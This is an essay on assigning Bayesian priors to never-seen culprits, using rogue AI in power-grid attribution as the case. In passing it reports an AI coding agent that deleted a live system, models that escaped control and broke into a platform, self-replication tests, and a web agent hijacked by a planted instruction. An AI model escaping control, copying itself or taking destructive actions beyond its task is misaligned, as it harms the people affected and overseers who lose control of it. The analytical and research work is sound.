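# How to assign a probability to a kind of actor never seen before: the case of rogue AI

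## What is being asked when the suspect is of a kind never seen before?

Attribution means deciding who or what caused an incident, such as a break-in, an outage or a cyberattack. Investigators seldom have proof at the start, so they estimate probabilities, largely from earlier incidents whose causes are known. This works poorly for a new kind of culprit, because no earlier incident has been traced to it. Statisticians, philosophers and intelligence analysts have all faced this problem in some form. A pressing recent example is an AI system that attacks somebody without any person telling it to.

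Take an invented case. Two states are in a military standoff, and an intrusion into the control systems of one of them shuts down part of its power grid. An analyst has to advise the government on who did it, and a wrong answer could lead to a strike on the wrong party. Before she looks at any trace from the network, she writes down four lines:

- rival state, 60%
- criminal group, 25%
- accident or insider, 10%
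- something else, 5%

None of these lines mentions an AI system acting without anyone's orders. If the analyst gives that explanation any probability, it is part of the 5%, along with the probability of every other cause she has not thought of.

### Where the figures come from and how evidence changes them

Each of the four figures is a prior, the probability that the analyst gives to an explanation before she weighs the evidence from the present incident. A natural source for a prior is a base rate, the share of past cases of some kind that had a particular cause. If investigators had traced 12 of 20 earlier grid intrusions during standoffs to the rival state, the base rate for the rival state would be 60% (these numbers, like the case, are invented). The 20 intrusions would be her reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes the rate.

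She had to choose that set, and her starting probability depends heavily on the choice. If she had used all intrusions into energy companies, including those in quiet years, ransom-seeking criminals might have made up most of the cases and the rival state might have started at 15%. It isn't clear that either set is correct. The narrower set is more like the present incident, but it has only 20 cases, so one or two wrong attributions would shift the rate noticeably. She can also depart from the base rate if she knows something that the old cases don't reflect, for instance that the rival state disbanded its best hacking unit last year.

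Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the rule for changing a prior in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability that an explanation is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 3. In odds form the theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

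Posterior odds are simply the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Written out for an explanation H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose the intruders left a ransom demand on the grid operator's screens. The analyst judges that a criminal group would do this 50% of the time and any other culprit perhaps 5% of the time, since a state might fake a demand to hide its involvement. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Her prior odds on a criminal group were 1 to 3, so her posterior odds are 10 to 3, or a probability of about 77%. The probability that the rival state did it drops from 60% to about 18%.

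Evidence changes the odds only if it is more probable under one explanation than the other, however vivid or alarming it is. The analyst also had to guess that any other culprit would leave a ransom demand 5% of the time. That guess is easy to overlook, and it is hard to know what an unnamed culprit would do.

### Three questions in one

"Could it have been a rogue AI?" sounds like a single question, but it contains three:

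- Does an actor of this kind exist?
- If it exists, how often would it cause incidents of this sort?
- Did it cause this one?

The answers about existence and frequency make up the prior. The answer about the present incident is the posterior, which the analyst can reach only by adding evidence from the incident.

Whether such an actor exists and how often it causes incidents are questions that need different evidence. A laboratory demonstration that an AI system could break into an industrial network makes it more plausible that such an actor exists or soon will, but it is almost no evidence of what happened to this grid on this night. Estimating frequency is demanding because it requires a record of similar incidents with known causes, including the many with ordinary causes. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026), a survey of the year's AI security incidents published in September,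 notes that most of them occurred during deliberately difficult cybersecurity evaluations, sometimes with the normal safeguards reduced. None involved an AI system independently launching an attack in the wild. Incidents like these can establish that an actor exists, but they leave it very uncertain how often one would get into a power grid during a standoff.

One confirmed attribution anywhere is enough to prove that this kind of actor exists, but we could know that it exists and still not know what caused a particular incident. Failing to find AI involvement in this grid also does not rule out the existence of such an actor.

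Public officials also conflate these questions. After a string of outages hit American air travel, banks and Microsoft's email service in November 2026, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks. He did not explain how he had arrived at that figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). He also passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI programs which write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems, but offered no technical evidence for it, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Investigators of the largest outage, which grounded flights nationwide for nearly five hours, were looking at a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas.

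Mullin was describing AI as a strain on old equipment, with no attacker involved, so the 98%, even if accurate, was the combined probability of his theory, a faulty router installation and every other technical failure. The remaining 2% can't be read as the probability of a rogue AI, because it also covers states, criminals and every other possible attacker. The expert argued from the existence of fast, self-repairing programs straight to the cause of these outages, without addressing how often such programs bring down a bank or an air traffic network.

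### Three kinds of AI involvement

"Rogue AI" is itself a loose phrase, and the analyst cannot put a probability on it until she has decided what it covers. Three classes need to be kept apart:

- A human-directed AI attack is an attack that an AI agent carries out, largely or wholly unaided, for a person who wanted it.
- A rogue AI actor is an AI system that harms outsiders through acts that nobody directing it intended or authorised.
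- A self-sustaining rogue AI is a rogue AI actor that keeps itself running outside its developer's control over time.

Google reported an example of the human-directed kind in November 2026. Its investigators found an unsecured server running a system called exploit_agent, which compared software code before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reported that the operator seemed, judging by the victims, to be interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and that the comments in a configuration file were in Russian. Even if the operator did little by hand, somebody built the system and wanted the break-ins. In the grid case, the analyst would put such an attack under "rival state" or "criminal group", with AI as the weapon,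 and would not need to add a new line to the list.

A rogue AI actor does need a new line, because no person or government behind it wanted the result. This divides suspects by intent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between intentional harm, where a malicious operator deploys an agent to do damage, and unintentional harm, where the operator had a legitimate purpose but the agent misread the goal, pursued it too far or had the wrong settings.

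Chocron and colleagues classify hijacked agents differently from this report. They describe a browsing agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page and starts sending private data to a stranger. They classify this as unintentional harm because the agent's operator meant no harm. But whoever planted the instruction did mean harm, and was in effect directing the agent. That person is the culprit an analyst would need to name, so this report counts the case as a human-directed attack.

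The rogue AI line also overlaps with the "accident" line. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes an incident from December 2025. An Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service went down for 13 hours. If a contractor's maintenance agent did something similar to a power grid, one analyst would call it an accident and another would attribute it to a rogue AI actor, and either label would be defensible. An analyst has to decide which line covers such cases before assigning probabilities, because the lines add up to 100% only if no case counts under two of them.

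Directed and rogue attacks are distinct in principle but hard to tell apart from inside a damaged network. Chocron and colleagues point out that the evidence is split between parties. The victim sees the intruder's actions and the addresses they came from, while the company that hosts the AI model holds the logs that tie those actions to a customer's account. Suppose the grid operator's records show thousands of commands at a speed no human could manage. That favours an AI agent over a person at a keyboard. But an agent would work at that speed whether or not somebody had aimed it at the grid, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations stays close to 1, and the analyst has to rely on her prior. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls attacks masterminded by humans "much more common" than rogue ones, which is plausible, though the article gives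 no counts.

### Is the count zero?

The answer depends on the class of incident. A case is confirmed when the evidence establishes its cause and the main rival explanations cannot account for that evidence. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not check their detection methods against real incidents of lost control "because none have been confirmed". But in the same paper they credited an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents. By August the institute was reporting 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* in the Hindustan Times.

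These figures conflict less than they seem to. The observatory searches conversation logs that users have shared for scheming, deception and similar behaviour, which Bollinger and colleagues treat as precursors. They themselves studied more serious cases, in which an agent escapes and gathers resources or drifts beyond its limits inside an institution. An analyst who took 11.3 a day as the frequency of rogue AI actors would be using a reference class made up mostly of episodes that look nothing like an intrusion into a power grid.

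By late 2026 there were confirmed cases of rogue AI actors. The first was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covered the intrusion after OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. Within days, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed further cases, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

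Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench to test for the abilities an AI in the self-sustaining class would need: obtaining resources, copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up copies on other computers and persisting there for long periods. The five leading models they tested, now well out of date, could do many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

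Later models have come closer. In an Anthropic study from October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried small models on cheap internet-connected hardware such as off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman thought small models might match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

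People disagree about how close that brings a real case. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* noted that the tests ran on an emulated network with a trivial security hole. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told the outlet that he expects self-replicating models to arrive but considers their form and consequences "a completely open question". Replication alone would not settle whether a case was rogue AI or a human-directed AI attack. If a criminal released a self-copying model and it did what he wanted, the attack would be human-directed, however long the model survived.

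As far as published reports show, nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI by the start of December 2026. Anthropic said in October that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence that such systems are rare or absent, but it is weaker evidence than if a search capable of finding one had found none. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose uses the logs of companies that host AI models, and a system running its own weights on hijacked devices would leave no such logs. Bollinger and colleagues also warn that outsiders can see less as AI agents move from cloud services to local machines.

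## Why should the prior never be zero, and how small may it be?

The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, argued against giving a probability of zero to anything that could be true. The ordinary laws of probability permit such a zero, but Lindley objected that someone who assigns it could never learn that she was wrong. He proposed adding a ban on such zeros to the axioms of Bayesian statistics. By his argument, the analyst should not give a self-sustaining rogue AI a probability of zero just because nobody has confirmed one.

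Lindley called the ban on zero priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell. In August 1650 the English general wanted the Church of Scotland to stop supporting Charles II. The Church's leaders believed they were acting on the Word of God, and Cromwell wrote asking them to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge University statistics programme, gives this background and paraphrases the rule from one of Lindley's books: assign probability 0 only to statements that logic can show to be false, and 1 only to those it can show to be true.

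The exception for logic is narrow, covering only claims that proof or calculation can settle. Lindley's example is the millionth digit of pi. A 10% chance that it is a 7 is reasonable until you work it out, after which the probability should be 0 or 1. Logic cannot settle the claim that no AI system has ever attacked a power grid on its own, which only describes the record so far. Nor can it settle the claim that no AI system could do so, which is about engineering and might be well supported.

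In his best-known illustration, Lindley advised giving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If you gave it zero, he wrote, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and you would remain unmoved. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces the passage.

### What a zero does to the evidence

Let H be the explanation that a rogue AI actor caused the intrusion, and let E be whatever the investigators find. If the prior P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives:

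P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

If the prior is zero, the posterior is also zero no matter how well the explanation fits the evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies that fit, P(E | H), by the prior. The one exception is evidence that every other explanation rules out completely. P(E) is then zero as well, and the theorem gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Evidence can raise a small prior, but not a prior of zero. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, compares a musician's claim to an unusual skill with a drunk's claim to predict coin flips. If both keep succeeding, both claims become more credible, though the musician's remains the more credible of the two. But anyone who began by thinking it impossible for drunks to predict coin flips will still give the drunk's claim a probability of zero, however many flips he calls correctly.

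Logarithms show how far a zero is from a merely small number. They turn the multiplication in the odds form of the theorem into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

On a base-10 log-odds scale, odds of 1 to 100 are −2, odds of 1 to a billion are −9, and even odds are 0. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 1, and a ratio of 1,000 adds 3, so reaching even odds takes 2 units of evidence from the first prior and 9 from the second. A probability of zero has log odds of minus infinity, and adding any finite number to that still gives minus infinity. A probability of 1 has log odds of plus infinity. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains, only infinitely strong evidence could move someone from finite log odds to either extreme.

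A zero also distorts the probabilities of the other explanations. Suppose the analyst drops "something else" from her list and scales up the other three probabilities to total 100%, so that the rival state starts at 63%. The investigators then discover that the intruder spent most of its time searching for a file of no value to a government or a thief. She judges that the chance of this was 1 in 1,000 if the rival state was responsible and 1 in 10,000 under each of the other two explanations. Her probability for the rival state rises to 94%, even though the finding was unlikely under that explanation, because it was even less likely under the other two and she had ruled out anything else.

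If she had kept 1% for a rogue AI actor, and judged that such an actor would behave like this half the time, the same finding would have raised that 1% to about 88% and cut the rival state's probability to about 11%. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. In a military standoff, giving rogue AI no probability could contribute to a strike on the wrong country.

Another reason Lindley gave for the rule is that two people who start far apart will eventually agree if they see enough suitable data and each assigns some probability to what the other thinks possible. If one is certain that the other's explanation is impossible, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

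### How small is too small?

Cromwell's rule forbids a prior of zero but sets no minimum above it, so two analysts can both follow the rule, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the evidence from the grid is 10,000 times more probable if a rogue AI was responsible than if anyone else was. An analyst who started at one in a hundred is now 99% sure that it was a rogue AI. A colleague who started at one in a billion now puts the probability at one in 100,000 and goes on investigating the rival state.

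More data would eventually bring them together, but a single incident provides only a limited amount. If the strongest evidence this damaged network can provide has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, a hypothesis with a prior below about 1 in 10,000 will stay under 50% whatever the investigators find, so the prior has the same effect as zero when they name the most probable culprit.

A very small prior needs as much support as a large one, even if it seems cautious. Assigning one in a billion means expecting a rogue AI actor to have caused about one of every billion incidents like this one. Nobody has records of a billion grid intrusions, so the figure would have to rest on an argument that such systems cannot get in or would almost never try. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, it is hard to see what that argument would be for rogue AI actors in general. There might still be one for a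 particular grid, for instance if its controls have no connection to any outside network.

People often give tiny probabilities without any argument. Gelman (2015) discusses a remark by Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, that the reasoning behind one such judgement was so vague that people more usually just wrote "1/5,000,000" without explanation. Lindley thought statisticians could do better. He argued that scientists start a research programme when they meet a hard measurement problem, and that the assessment of probabilities deserves the same treatment. Several methods can produce a probability from a record with no cases, and they don't all give the same number.

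### Zeros that nobody chose

An analyst is more likely to give rogue AI a probability of zero by accident than on purpose. The simplest way is to leave it out. If a list of explanations has no line for rogue AI and no "something else" line that covers it, the other lines take the whole 100%. Rounding can also produce a zero. A spreadsheet that shows whole percentages will display 0.4% as 0%, and if another analyst copies the displayed figure into her own calculation as a prior, no later evidence can raise the probability above zero.

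Choosing a statistical model can also set a prior to zero. In Lindley's example, somebody treats a long string of 0s and 1s as the flips of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the model still gives a probability of one half that the next digit is a 1. The person never claimed that a biased coin was impossible, but choosing the model gave that possibility a prior of zero.

Allowing for every possible bias solves this problem, but the improved model still doesn't account for the order of the digits. If the string alternates between 0 and 1, half of its digits are 1s, so the model predicts a 1 with a probability of about one half, even though anyone looking at the string could guess the next digit. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can predict alternation, but not a string that endlessly repeats 011. Each model gives zero probability to the pattern that the next one allows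 for. Software that attributes intrusions to known hacking groups, with no option for an unknown one, would likewise give zero probability to an unknown group.

The user may not be able to detect this problem from her own probabilities. Lindley cites a result by the statistician Philip Dawid that people with consistent probabilities are always certain they are well calibrated. That is, they are certain that the things they call 70% probable will happen 70% of the time. This holds even for the person who sees 100 zeros and still expects a fair coin.

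The official terms that intelligence analysts use for probability also make it hard to express very small ones. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a probability in words to choose from a fixed set of terms. The lowest band, "almost no chance" or "remote", runs from 1% to 5%, and the highest runs from 95% to 99%. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets out a similar scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), where the lowest band, "remote chance", covers everything from just above 0% to about 5%.

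Both scales respect Cromwell's rule on paper, since neither has a term for 0% or 100%. But neither can separate 0.1% from 1%:

| Prior | US term | UK term | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none; the scale starts at 1% | remote chance | about 50% |
| 1% | almost no chance, or remote | remote chance | about 91% |

An American analyst who must pick a term for 0.1% would presumably round it up to "almost no chance", and a reader could not then tell it from 1%. Yet after the same evidence, in the directive's terms, the explanation that started at 0.1% has a "roughly even chance" and the one that started at 1% is "very likely". A busy official may also take "almost no chance" to mean "no" and stop asking about the possibility.

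One reason to use words, PHIA explains, is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could seem more precise than it is. *ICs Struggle to Express* describes an experiment with percentages that the Defense Intelligence Agency began in January 1976 in two of its major product lines. Under PHIA's present common analytical standards, analysts who use other probabilistic language should state and explain what it means, which would seem to allow "about 1 in 1,000". Under the American directive, analysts should pay particular attention to alternative explanations when improbable events could have a high impact. They could therefore discuss a rogue AI at length and still have no approved term for a probability of 0.1%.

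### Objections to the rule

An analyst can give every conceivable culprit a probability above zero, including a rogue AI, a secret society and a time traveller, without the total passing 100%. The number of culprits would be a serious objection if the rule required a noticeable share for each, but it requires only something above zero. The analyst could give half of her 5% for "something else" to the first unusual explanation, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on without end. The total would never exceed 5%, and the tenth explanation would get about 0.005%. Computer scientists have devised "universal priors", which spread probability over an endless range of hypotheses and generally give less to the more complicated ones. According to Arbital, all the sensible ones so far avoid giving any hypothesis a probability of exactly zero.

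This answers the mathematical complaint better than the practical one, because nobody can write down an endless list. In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician George Barnard denied that anyone could ever enumerate all the hypotheses, which is a reason for reserving some probability for unlisted ones. Lindley accepted that people have to work with simplified models that leave some possibilities out. He showed that if the simplified model has a probability of 1 − ε of being right, treating it as certain changes any other probability by less than 2ε. Leaving out an explanation with a prior of 0.1% would therefore shift the analyst's other figures by less than 0.2 percentage points.

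That guarantee holds only while the model remains probable. Surprising evidence can make the omitted explanation the leading one, as the search for the worthless file did in the grid example, and Lindley advises abandoning the model at that point. The analyst has to notice the surprise herself, because a calculation that omits the right explanation will keep producing confident figures. I think this is a good reason to list rogue AI actors separately and leave time travellers off the list. There are confirmed cases of rogue AI actors, so evidence pointing to one is much more likely to turn up.

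The rule against zero priors is harder to apply to continuous quantities. If a dart can land anywhere on a board, the probability that it lands on one exact point is zero, yet it always lands on some point. Philosophers call the principle that every possible event should have a positive probability "regularity". They disagree about whether examples like this refute it or require infinitely small probabilities that are still greater than zero. Lindley avoided the problem by changing the requirement for continuous quantities so that every region of the board, however small, must have a positive probability. An analyst choosing among a handful of culprits has a finite list, so she can apply the original rule unchanged.

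The objection to a nonzero prior that matters most in practice is that even a minute probability of a bad enough outcome can outweigh every other consideration in a decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. When nobody can say which probability is right, a policy based on expected deaths depends on a guess. Anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe can then demand resources to prevent it, unless its probability is set to zero.

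A prior of zero would stop the analyst from learning from evidence that the danger was real. Cromwell's rule governs what she believes, but a government can adopt a separate rule for what it acts on. It might decline to spend money on any risk below one in a million, while she keeps the risk in her calculations so that new evidence can raise it above the threshold. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and many small risks that each fall below it could add up to a large one. In the grid case, the government could also do grave harm either by striking an innocent state or by failing to answer a real attack. A tiny probability of a rogue AI would not settle that choice, but a probability of 10% or 20% might well be a reason to wait.

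## What number can be drawn from a record with no cases?

Analysts usually get a base rate by dividing cases by incidents, which fails when there are no cases. Suppose investigators settled on a cause for each of 100 past intrusions into power grids, and it was never a rogue AI. The base rate would be zero, which Cromwell's rule forbids as a prior. Analysts were in much the same position with rogue AI actors before July 2026, and they still are with self-sustaining rogue AI.

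A hundred incidents without a case is some evidence that such culprits are uncommon. The methods below give estimates from about 0.1% to 1%, and one of them gives an upper bound of 3%.

### Three quick estimates

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined somebody who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how probable another sunrise is. By his rule of succession, something that has happened k times in n trials will happen on the next trial with probability:

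(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With k = 0 and n = 100 this comes to 1/102, or about 1%.

The rule assumes that every incident has the same unknown chance, s, of being the work of a rogue AI. It also assumes that, before opening the file, the analyst considers every value of s from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary incidents to the file, one caused by a rogue AI and one not. An analyst who really held this prior would start out expecting rogue AI to be behind half of all grid intrusions.

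Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior equivalent to adding only half an imaginary case and half an imaginary non-case to the record. The estimate is then 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. Jeffreys' prior also averages 50%, but it is concentrated near 0% and 100%, as if rogue AI probably caused either almost no intrusions or almost all of them. It puts the probability that s is below 1% at about 6%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, so the estimate falls faster when the record contains no cases.

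Both priors belong to a family called beta distributions. Beta(a, b) amounts to a imaginary cases and b imaginary non-cases, so Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Jeffreys' is Beta(0.5, 0.5). After n incidents without a case, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the estimate for the next incident is:

a / (a + b + n)

The closer a is to zero, the closer the estimate is to zero, and nothing in the file tells the analyst where to stop.

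Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors are both meant to express ignorance, but on a record with no cases Laplace's gives about twice the probability that Jeffreys' does. Agresti, in a history of Bayesian methods for this kind of data, notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors in 1956 because a prior that is uniform on a different scale gives a different result. For example, an analyst might have no reason to favor a share between 1% and 10% over one between 0.1% and 1%, but the uniform prior makes the higher range ten times as probable. Even so, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer Laplace's prior among those meant to be uninformative.

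Hanley and Lippman-Hand avoided choosing a prior in a 1983 medical paper on what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong so far. Their rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the chance of the event, which is 3% for this file. If rogue AI's true share is s, the chance that 100 independent incidents all have some other cause is (1 − s)^100. The bound is the value of s at which that chance falls to 5%:

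(1 − s)^100 = 0.05
s = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So if rogue AI caused more than about 3% of grid intrusions, a record of 100 intrusions with none caused by rogue AI would occur less than 5% of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications, provided the report covers more than 30 patients. The bound requires independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' prior, as the analyst uses them here, also require independent incidents and a constant probability.

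Unlike the other two numbers, the 3% is an upper limit, the highest probability reasonably consistent with the record. It isn't an estimate of how likely the next intrusion is to involve a rogue AI. For that, the analyst needs a prior of some kind. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, looked for a way to avoid using a prior when a detector has counted no events. He found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, which doesn't use priors, and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian methods.

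### Using what the analyst already knows

An analyst who must have a prior anyway may as well use one she believes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this matters most when the count is zero. Data from many cases outweigh any reasonable prior, but when there are no cases, priors chosen for their neutrality give very different answers. The usual neutral priors also all put half their probability on the event happening more than half the time.

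Their main example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, concerns the contrast agents that radiologists give patients before some scans. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Simple division gives zero. Neither number is much help to a doctor choosing between the two agents.

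Winkler and colleagues start instead from the old agent's risk of 0.15%. They suppose that a doctor, before seeing any results, would expect the new agent to carry about the same risk and would be 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. The beta distribution Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements. Adding 167 patients without a reaction makes it Beta(0.042, 194.96). The estimated risk to the next patient is then 0.042/195, or about 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

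The example is persuasive about using prior knowledge, but this particular prior makes the estimate very sensitive to the data. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, 167 patients would get through without a reaction about 78% of the time, yet that unsurprising result cuts the estimate to a seventh of what it was. This happens because the prior rests on only 0.042 of an imaginary case. Under such a prior, the new agent is probably almost harmless but has a small chance of being much more dangerous than the old one, and a clean record quickly makes the dangerous possibility improbable.

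Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, discusses the same choice and calls the imaginary cases "virtual successes". Suppose someone starts by giving an event a 1 in 100 chance per trial, then sees 100 trials without it. With 1 virtual success, the estimate falls to 1 in 200. With 0.1, it falls to 1 in 1,100, which Davidson thinks is far too large a drop unless there was reason to expect either a very high chance or a very low one. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. An analyst who states her expected share of rogue AI intrusions, but not how firmly she holds it, has therefore given only one of the two numbers that define her prior.

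The other example in Winkler and colleagues' paper is about caution. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. The chance that Casey had it depended on the test's false positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive.

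If false positives never happen, Casey certainly had the disorder. If they happen as often as the rule of three allows, 3 times in 13,000, the chance that she had it was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a prior of Beta(1, 999). Combined with the 13,000 negatives, this gave an estimated false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. The rule of three's upper bound was a cautious estimate of the test's error rate, but it was not a cautious basis for diagnosis because it made the disorder look less likely.

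The grid analyst would run the same risk if she entered 3% for rogue AI to be on the safe side. The extra probability has to come from the other explanations, so guarding against a strike on an innocent state would make a real attack look less likely. The errors also add up. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule of three, warns that people who combine several of the rule's bounds end up more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. If the analyst gave 3% to each of ten kinds of culprit with no recorded cases, together they would take up 30% of her probability.

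### The chance of some new kind

Biologists who sample animals in an unfamiliar forest also have to reason about what they haven't seen. They want to know how likely it is that the next animal will belong to a species missing from their notes. Turing found a remarkably simple answer and passed it on to his colleague I. J. Good, who published it with proofs in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). If n₁ species appear exactly once in a sample of N animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about:

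n₁ / N

You can see why by removing one animal from the sample and checking whether its species is still among the rest. It will be missing only if that animal was the only one of its kind. If you do this with each of the N animals in turn, you get a "new" species n₁ times.

Suppose states, criminal groups and insiders carried out 97 of the 100 intrusions in the analyst's file, with many cases each. The other three each involved a kind of culprit that appears only once: a student showing off, a security researcher who went too far and a rival energy company. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next culprit will be of a kind not in the file is then 3/100, or 3%.

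This figure is rough. Good assumed a random sample from an unchanging population and warned that the method works better the larger n₁ is, and here n₁ is only 3. If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is unsuitable as a prior. The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts her file. If she put all three oddities under "private individuals and firms", n₁ would be 0, and if she split the criminal groups by method, it might be 10.

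The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed a different rule in 1838. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains it with an urn that holds one black ball and t coloured balls, one for each kind known at the start. Whenever somebody draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. If they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls and only one of them is black, so the chance of a new kind on the next draw is:

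1 / (N + t + 1)

With 100 incidents and three kinds of culprit known at the start, that is 1/104, or just under 1%.

De Morgan's rule looks like something he made up to avoid a zero, and he gave no clear argument for it. Zabell found an argument for it in the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, which deals with the patterns that samples make. People can have opinions about these patterns without knowing which species exist. They can judge, for example, whether two animals will turn out to be of the same species, even though they can't assign a probability to a species they have never imagined. Starting from a natural form of ignorance about these patterns, and from no known kinds, Zabell derives a chance of θ/(N + θ) that the next observation is of a new kind. De Morgan's rule is the case where θ, the weight of the black ball, is 1.

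The analyst still has to choose θ. With θ = 1, her file gives a probability of 1/101, and with θ = 5 it gives 5/105, or nearly 5%. For a given θ, the result also does not depend on how varied the file is, while the Good–Turing estimate rises with the number of culprits who appear only once.

All of these figures give the chance that the culprit is of some new kind. A rogue AI is one possibility, and others include an unknown extremist movement, a test that a contractor forgot to report, and things nobody has thought of. To get a prior for rogue AI, the analyst also needs to estimate what share of new kinds would turn out to be rogue AI, and her file doesn't contain that number. If the chance of a new kind is 1% and she puts the share at a quarter, her prior for rogue AI is 0.25%.

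Adding rogue AI to the list by name and using Laplace's rule for several categories doesn't solve this problem. With 100 cases and four categories, the rule gives an unseen category a probability of 1/(100 + 4), or about 1%. But if the analyst splits rogue AI into five types, according to what went wrong with the system, there are eight categories. Each type of rogue AI then gets 1/108, and together they get 4.6%, more than four times the earlier figure, even though she has learned nothing new.

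### A prior with two layers

Unlike an unimagined species, rogue AI was described long before anyone confirmed a case, so an analyst can ask separately whether such actors exist and how active they would be. Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors combine these questions. Both assign zero probability to the possibility that rogue AI causes no intrusions, so an analyst who used either could see a million clean incidents and still be certain that rogue AI actors were at large. That certainty goes against the spirit of Cromwell's rule, since logic can't show that such actors exist.

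A two-layer prior includes a separate probability that there are no rogue AI actors at large. The first layer is the chance that such actors are at large and able to reach outsiders' systems. The second is the share of grid intrusions they would cause if they were. In his forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Davidson similarly gives 10% to 20% of his initial weight to the possibility that nobody can build it. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

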